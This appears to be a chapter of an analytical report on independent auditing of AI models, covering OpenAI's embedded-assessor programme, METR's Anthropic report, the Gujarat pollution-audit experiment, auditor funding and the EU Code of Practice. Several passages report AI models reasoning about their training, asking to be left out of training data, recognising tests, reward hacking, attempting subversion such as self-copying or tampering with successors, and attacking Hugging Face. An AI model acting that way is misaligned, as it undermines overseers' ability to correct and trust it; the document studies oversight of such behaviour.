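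The discovery came from reading what the model wrote, including its reasoning before it acted, and did not require examining the model's internals. This is consistent with the AuditBench results, in which a lot of varied output was often more useful than a view of the internals. An auditor of a closed model could have made the same discovery only if the developer let outsiders see the full reasoning.

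Højmark and Newman say that GLM-5.3 reasons this way "occasionally", which shows that it happens but is too vague to compare the model with others or to tell whether a later version has improved. Published weights should help, because anyone can download the model from its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, and run the same kinds of test thousands of times to count how often it reasons this way. Researchers could also delete the passage about training from the model's reasoning, let it continue from there and see whether it chooses a different action. That would show whether the reasoning affects what the model does.

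None of this would show what happened while GLM-5.3 was being trained, which is when such reasoning matters most. The finished weights don't include a record of the model's earlier attempts or of which ones earned a reward. OpenAI has such records for its own models, and has reported similar reasoning by an internal model during training. In some cases that model's output included a request to be left out of the training data. Højmark and Newman urge other developers to disclose any such reasoning they find. They also want outside evaluators to search the training records, which would mean working inside the developer.

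## OpenAI's embedded assessors: auditing when the developer controls access

Højmark and Newman wanted outside evaluators to search developers' training records, which can't be done from published weights. In November 2026 their organisation, Apollo Research, got a chance to do this at OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. OpenAI agreed to let staff from Apollo and three other organisations work inside the company as "embedded assessors". They can see information that isn't available from a downloaded model, but only if OpenAI agrees to show it to them.

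### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a closed model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests are insufficient. First, a model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by running copies of itself without permission or tampering with its successor. Second, the danger depends partly on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. Third, models can recognise tests, as K3 did in Agarwal's audit.

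As an example, Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo thinks testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But its second reason is hard to dispute, since no one can tell from a file of weights whether anyone was watching the model.

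*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They would examine how the developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It adds that embedding evaluators allows deeper access under stronger security controls, which matters to a company unwilling to send its training records to outsiders.

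Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised this kind of access on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out and Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

### What the four assessors examine

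OpenAI announced the programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to study subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developer's intentions. They are to assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised access to selected models and copies saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them.

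The use of specific claims follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. A specific claim gives the auditor something definite to test, as OLMo's documentation did at DEF CON.

METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can test copies of the model from different points in the run, and read records of the model's attempts and of what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities, but only within this run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors.

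Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is examining OpenAI's tests more than its models, to find out how well the tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will have six weeks on site from early December. They can read the unedited reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. A larger assessment should follow in early 2027, though the details aren't settled.

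Goodfire, the company whose sparse autoencoders AuditBench used, is studying models' internal activity to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is barely an audit in Brundage and colleagues' sense, because it is not mainly meant to produce a result that other people can rely on.

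Transluce is not accepting a fee, though OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Declining the fee removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

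### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive.

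Interviews matter because an auditor with only documents and transcripts has to guess where to look, as AuditBench's investigator did. An engineer who remembers something odd happening during training could save the auditor a long search.

Engineers have to feel free to speak to the embedded assessors, though. Only weeks before the pilot began, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the company says they mishandled sensitive information, while they say it punished them for being outspoken. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak and Balesni had close ties to the assessors. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging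 Face incident, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo.

Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissals is correct, and the three people who just lost their jobs aren't neutral. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, employees who saw colleagues dismissed over sensitive information will probably be careful around assessors who publish reports.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Some limits are reasonable, because Slack messages contain trade secrets and private matters, and a new employee of a large company doesn't see everything either. But Altman himself chose an employee's access as the standard.

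### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI's agreements with earlier testers, excerpts of which it published in 2025, gave it a great deal of control over what testers could disclose. Testers needed written approval to publish, and anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential. In one excerpt, the agreement's own terms were confidential too. A looser agreement let researchers publish non-commercial work on released models without approval and ended most secrecy obligations after two years.

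The 2026 terms are better for the public. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement. OpenAI may ask it to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can say publicly how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will also list every request for further access and OpenAI's answer, and describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

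Apollo's rule about conversations is more awkward because Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the employee said.

Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models Apollo's first argument was about. If Transluce found a worrying result in one of them, it could tell OpenAI's management and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public.

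That committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and, finally, the committee. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, and the committee may be willing to overrule management, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. The terms Transluce describes include no appeal to a regulator, court or other outside body.

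OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles it issued in September (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). LAION had complained that Stanford gave it no such time. The delay is easier to justify for a closed model than for an open one, because the developer of a closed model can give every user the fix before attackers read about the flaw.

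### METR's report on Anthropic

METR had already published an assessment based on inside information about another closed developer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

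Testing Claude from outside could not have established this finding, because it concerns the company's rate of progress and the reasons for it, which nobody could determine from a single model, even with the weights. NPR reports that the finding prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and calls from some people in the field for new regulation.

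But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. This concern is serious, because if METR is right about the acceleration, a detailed account of how Anthropic achieved it would be valuable to every competitor. Still, readers see METR's conclusion with only a small part of its best evidence, and they cannot judge whether Anthropic removed more than it needed to. They have to trust METR, which may be reasonable, since it published a finding that contradicted Anthropic's own report. With CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek, by contrast, sceptics downloaded the same model and tried the experiment again.

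METR had used a similar procedure with several developers earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than for each new model, so it can cover systems that a company never releases.

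### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called his account a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two were still negotiating.

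As quoted by Faisal, Chen doesn't specify what the access will be. The word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might offer more later, which would fit a two-stage plan. However, the announcement described the first stage as including several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke is right about the scope, OpenAI has offered much less than that. OpenAI may be able to argue that it never promised more, because the announcement referred to "selected" models and "relevant" data.

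Apollo had accepted imperfect terms from the start. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), it had said earlier that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and Apollo Research gave its announcement a cautious title, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access now offered is too limited to assess the four claims.

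It is easy to see why. One part of one model's training says nothing about the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Even for the claim about training, a clean result would mean little. Suppose there is an even chance that somewhere in ten stages of training, exactly one stage encouraged subversion, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Apollo examines one stage, would certainly notice the problem there, and finds nothing. The chance that there is a problem somewhere is now

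(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47,

compared with 0.5 before the audit. If OpenAI chose the stage, and chose one it already believed to be clean, the result would mean even less.

Apollo could at least complain in public less than three weeks after the programme was announced, whereas a tester under the strictest earlier agreements might have had to keep the terms secret. The right to describe the limits on its work gives an assessor some leverage, because OpenAI loses much of the benefit of inviting assessors if they say they can't do the job. Public complaints could also weaken OpenAI's case against publicly led oversight of AI. Faisal reports that the company resists it on the grounds that the US government lacks the necessary expertise, and points to outside organisations such as Apollo as the alternative. But Apollo cannot make OpenAI hand over anything, and if Apollo withdraws,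 nobody will assess the claims.

### What the weights settle and what they leave hidden

Moonshot has no such power over a researcher who has downloaded K3. It can't veto staff, reject a request, stop the work after six weeks or remove a paragraph from the report, and the researcher keeps the model even after a dispute with Moonshot.

That freedom covers only some of the questions Apollo wants to answer. Anyone with K3's weights and enough computing power can check whether demanding tests bring out subversion, including by fine-tuning the model or examining its internals. They can partly test whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable by checking whether it appears in what the model writes, but they can't test whether Moonshot's monitors would have caught it. The weights contain no record of what training rewarded or what the model did on Moonshot's own machines.

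Internal use matters even when a model will later be released openly, because the developer has it first. Moonshot had K3.1 Pro, with all its hacking ability, before anyone outside could download it. The published weights don't show what precautions Moonshot took in that time.

After release, many other organisations set the procedures that matter. A bank that uses K3 as an agent decides what the agent may do, who monitors it and what happens when it misbehaves. An assessor embedded at Moonshot would see none of this. The bank could invite its own assessor, who could examine the model without Moonshot's consent.

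There is no public sign that DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has let independent assessors work inside the company. OpenAI has also published open-weight models, but the reviewers of its gpt-oss study had much narrower access than embedded assessors, as did DeepSeek's referees at *Nature*. The Apertus project comes closest in one respect, because its published data, code and intermediate copies of the model let outsiders study the training without asking for permission, but those files don't record what staff argued about or which warnings they dismissed.

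Open-weight developers have had less reason to offer access beyond the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic made their pledges under heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face attack. A company that has published its weights can also say, with some justification, that anyone can already examine its model. But it could still invite assessors to see how the model was trained and used.

### Testing without an invitation

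OpenAI's embedded assessors have agreements that define what they may do. Researchers who test a closed service uninvited have only its terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. The company can suspend their accounts, much as OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access, and might also sue for breach of contract.

Auditors in the United States also face legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are entitled to see information don't break it merely by having an improper motive for looking. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it is unclear whether looking for political bias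 or bad medical advice counts as security research. The uncertainty probably does most harm by discouraging people from starting such work.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action, and Longpre, Klyman and colleagues later included this protection in their reporting system. A technical safe harbour would stop a company from suspending accounts over good-faith research. The technical safe harbour is harder to run, because a researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks just like a person who wants to make one. One solution is to have a university or another trusted body vet researchers in advance, so that the company doesn't choose its own critics. Neither promise would give researchers more access to the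 model than a customer has.

Downloading the weights removes most of this problem. A researcher who runs K3 on their own machine isn't accessing anyone else's computer and has no account to lose, so they can try a thousand jailbreaks overnight without asking anyone. They still have to follow the licence and the laws on what the model produces, such as those on abuse images. Public weights also don't make it any more lawful to run an experiment in which the model attacks a real website.

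The protection is also worth most to people who can afford the hardware. Others will probably send their questions to a hosting company, whose terms of service then apply.

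## The Gujarat experiment: how an auditor's pay changes what is reported

An auditor who has downloaded a model does not need the developer's money, but someone still has to pay for the audit, and whoever pays may influence the report. Some of the clearest evidence of how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there that changed who hired and paid factories' pollution auditors.

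### How factories bought their audits

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court required yearly audits from factories that were likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator considered the audit reports too unreliable to act on, even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. Prices suggested that many auditors were skipping some measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost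 about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

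- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

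Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with independent readings in both groups.

### False reports and actual pollution

The old system's reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. Auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean, perhaps because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

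Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements justified. The new system reduced that gap by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported compliance less often at the plants with the new system, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the experiment.

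Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

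The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cut their pollution were mostly the worst polluters, and they remained over the limit. These plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

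### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't show which part of the new system made the difference, because every plant under that system got all the changes together. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that some parts would work alone. If nobody checks the auditors' work, they can take a higher fee without doing better work. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains profitable, even when somebody occasionally repeats the measurements. And assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

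The accuracy bonus started a year later, so there is some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump.

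The higher fee seems not to have been enough by itself. Doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only about 21,000. Even with the bonus, the highest rate was only 17,500 rupees above the lowest. On these averages, an auditor would have made more money by inventing the readings, so the auditors probably also cared about something else, such as losing their certificates now that somebody was checking.

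### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors had a list of pollutants and a legal limit for each. An AI auditor often has to work out what to look for, and can please a developer without falsifying anything, by choosing easy tests or stopping once the model has passed enough of them to look respectable. So although AI auditors face a similar temptation, the 80% reduction can't be used to predict what the same reforms would achieve for AI audits.

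Repeat checks should be easier with open models than with factories. Emissions vary from day to day, whereas a second auditor can test exactly the same file as the first. The checks also need not be very frequent. If an auditor falsifies ten reports and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that somebody checks at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

However, repeating a test does not expose a flaw that neither auditor looked for. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor could make this worse, because both would have a reason to run the same familiar tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which whoever hires the auditor secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. For AI, a funder could slip a model with one of AuditBench's planted behaviours into an auditor's workload and pay a bonus for finding it. The model would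 have to be obscure, because an auditor could detect a change to a famous one by comparing its hash with that of the published file.

Honest reports also need someone to act on them. Gujarat's regulator could have a factory's electricity cut off. By contrast, DeepSeek's downloads kept rising during months of unfavourable test results.

### Who pays, and what they want found

Every source of money or credit can bias an auditor, and the table gives the likely direction of each.

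| Source of reward | What it encourages auditors to find | What it may leave unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Evidence that supports a release, and flaws that are cheap to fix | Anything that might stop the release or end the contract |
| Governments | Security threats, and weaknesses in rival countries' models | Everyday harms, and faults that would embarrass domestic companies |
| Philanthropy | Risks the donor worries about | Other risks, and new versions released after the grant ends |
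| Customers | Failures in their own use of the model | Harm to everyone else |
| Insurers | Failures that lead to claims | Harm for which no policyholder would have to pay |
| Security vendors | Alarming flaws, especially ones their products address | Flaws they can't sell a remedy for, and models that do well |
| Academic credit | New methods and surprising results | Routine checks, repeat tests and minor models |

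People often behave better than their incentives encourage them to. CAISI, a US government body, published a result about DeepSeek's prices that did not support the government's case. But an organisation with one kind of funder will probably keep missing the same kinds of problem, which is a reason to have auditors with different kinds of funder.

Auditors of closed models depend on the developer for access, so refusing its money does not make them fully independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But the California lawmaker Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

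METR has said it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, but personal ties are harder to avoid in such a small field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics pointed out that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

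Customers already pay for some of this work. Curi cites Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients. The company's head of AI complains that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary with the prompt. A business about to install a model has good reason to want both measurements.

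But customers will tend to buy too little auditing of a model they share. Suppose that a thorough audit costs $400,000 and would save each of 1,000 companies $1,000. Together they would save $1 million, but none of them would spend $400,000 to save $1,000. Each would rather wait for another to pay for the audit and publish it. A company that does pay may keep the report to itself, and then the next customer has to buy the same audit.

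An insurer could solve part of this problem, because one audit would help it set prices for every policyholder that uses the model. Brundage and colleagues say that some insurers have instead excluded harm from AI, because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. A related argument in Fortune (2026) is that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks on which to base a price. Insurers therefore need audits before they can offer cover, while auditors need insurers as customers. Insurers are more likely to start with ordinary business losses. A bank might insure itself against an attacker hijacking its K3 agent, and the insurer would then want to know how easily that happens. But nobody is likely to buy a policy covering what a terrorist does with a copy of K3 stripped of its safeguards.

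### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a leading AI company state how far readers can rely on it, using one of four AI Assurance Levels. Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, Apollo, the product-testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Brundage and colleagues offer the following costs as loose estimates.

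A Level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs about $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors test several versions of a system through the company's service and see limited internal information, but mostly take the company's statements on trust. A Level 2 audit takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditors interview staff, read internal records, repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. They should be able to catch carelessness and selective reporting, but might miss a determined fraud.

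At Level 3, auditors stay for years, with full access to the weights and the authority to examine anything in the company. Level 4 is meant to detect even well-funded deception, with enough certainty to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Its methods include tamper-evident records and unannounced hardware inspections. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, the plan was to audit all leading developers at Level 1 and, soon, the most advanced at Level 2. The plan described Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

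The plan requires the money to come from somebody other than the audited company only from Level 3 upwards. Until those levels are feasible, it relies mainly on rules to limit the harm done when companies pay their own auditors. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company, and others on the team would disclose any they held. Audit firms would avoid depending heavily on one client, which other professions often define as getting 10 or 15% of their fees from it. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on an audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for an auditor with softer terms. Brundage and colleagues accept that these rules are not enough, and want progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

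They also want a body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It would be modelled on the board that the United States created to oversee company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. That reform still let companies hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the law did not require it.

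Gujarat's experience shows the risk of relying on accreditation. Its rules already provided for certificates, rotation and penalties, yet auditors still reported invented figures. The experiment added repeat measurements to check the auditors' reports. An oversight body for AI would therefore be much more useful if it repeated some of the auditors' tests than if it only inspected their paperwork.

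In September 2026 California's governor signed one law setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, Lost Coast Outpost reports. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the most advanced companies and whether it should define an adequate audit. As described, the two laws look more like Gujarat's original safeguards than the changes that worked there.

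### What open-weight developers could adopt

The four levels are built around information that closed developers keep private, so they fit open-weight models badly. Anyone who downloads K3 has the model access that the plan reserves for Level 3, but may lack Level 1 information such as an organisation chart and the company's formal statements about how it trained the model. An open-weight developer would have to answer auditors' questions to get even the lowest rating, and let them inside the company to get a higher one.

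The rules on independence are easier to transfer. Any auditor can disclose who paid for its work and what else it sells, without asking the developer. This disclosure would help CrowdStrike's readers as much as OpenAI's. An oversight body could also recheck an audit of an open model on its own computers, but for a closed model it would have to negotiate for access again.

Moonshot can't prevent a critical audit of K3, but it could still shop for auditors by commissioning five audits and advertising only the most favorable. Standard contracts would not stop that. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If auditors recorded these in a public register, readers could see when a report was missing. Auditors who work without a commission should register too, because a security vendor can also run five tests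 and publish only the most alarming result.

### When the audited company can pay

Companies in most industries normally pay their own auditors, and sometimes this works tolerably well. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because customers avoid goods without a trusted mark. A testing laboratory that approved dangerous products would damage the mark all its clients pay for, so it has a reason to reject a client's product if it is unsafe. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about reputation, and found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

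Reputation did not keep the Gujarat auditors honest, however, and it has also failed in richer markets. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. Credit ratings offer a more direct comparison. Duflo and colleagues describe research on companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

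Having developers pay for audits is therefore most likely to work when buyers insist on an audit, many developers need one, and somebody checks the auditors. The market for open models has little of this yet. Few developers make leading models, and people download the models with or without an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. If a health service used only audited models, a hosting company that wanted its business might pay for an audit of K3, even if Moonshot would not.

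A common fund is the alternative closest to the Gujarat experiment. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and small to sustain the work, and proposes that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund. This would make an auditor less financially dependent on the company it audits, as long as the companies did not control how the fund spent its money.

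The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether such a fund would last, because the researchers raised the money themselves and the factories did not have to contribute. The researchers tentatively put the gross costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. But most of those benefits went to the public, so a factory would not volunteer to pay. Developers that give their weights away have a similar reason not to pay, and some earn little from them. It might be easier to collect the money from the large hosting companies that sell access to open models. K3's licence already requires the biggest of them to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and that agreement could include a contribution to an independent fund.

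## The EU Code of Practice: outside evaluation as a duty

A court ordered Gujarat's factories to buy audits, but AI developers have mostly been free to decide whether outsiders test a model before its release, as OpenAI was with gpt-oss. The European Union has begun to limit that freedom with its AI Act, passed in 2024, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they pose. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this and when to bring in independent evaluators. Signing the Code is voluntary, so only companies that have signed it have a firm duty to use outside evaluators.

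### Which models the rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate models below this threshold.

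A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens for the base model behind R1, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or a third of the threshold. So R1 probably fell outside the strictest rules unless the Commission designated it. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights and would cross the line after about 16 trillion tokens. Several recent models have trained on more than that, so K3 is probably covered.

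Below the threshold, the Act exempts developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, though they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. These exemptions end once a model counts as a systemic risk, as the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also noted. Some open-weight models may not qualify anyway, because the exemptions require a licence that allows free use and modification. K3's licence probably doesn't meet this condition, because it requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with Moonshot.

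### What evaluators must receive

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. Appendix 3.5 requires qualified independent evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test the model for these risks. The developer must complete the full assessment before release and repeat it if new evidence seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

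The access terms, in Appendix 3.4, are close to what Casper and colleagues asked for in their work on audits. They cover the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering help. However, developers owe much of this only "as appropriate", so they can still argue that a particular test doesn't need it.

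Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days, or four weeks, appropriate for most tests. K3's weights were released only eleven days after its online service launched. OpenAI considered only recommendations on gpt-oss that it could carry out within 14 working days.

The developer chooses its evaluators and explains the choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model. There it must include any available outside evaluations, as far as confidentiality allows, and state whether they influenced the decision to release. Signatories publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

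For testing after release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access, and forbids retaliation against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This protection is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed, but it covers only evaluators who meet the company's published criteria.

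### Two ways to avoid an outside evaluation

A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different route to harm or have any known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this exemption a "pretty broad ranging clause" and gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of model together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it may not need to repeat the whole process for them.

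That seems sensible, but the reference model may never have had an outside evaluation. Any model released before the Code's publication can be the reference, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The exception should be harder to use when the reference model is closed and the new one is open. Samwald and colleagues list the method of release and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk, so a model that scores the same as a closed one could still be more dangerous once people can download and alter it. On this reading, OpenAI could not have avoided outside evaluation of a model like gpt-oss just by showing that it scored no higher than o3. But the Code doesn't state this explicitly, and the developer first decides whether the exception applies.

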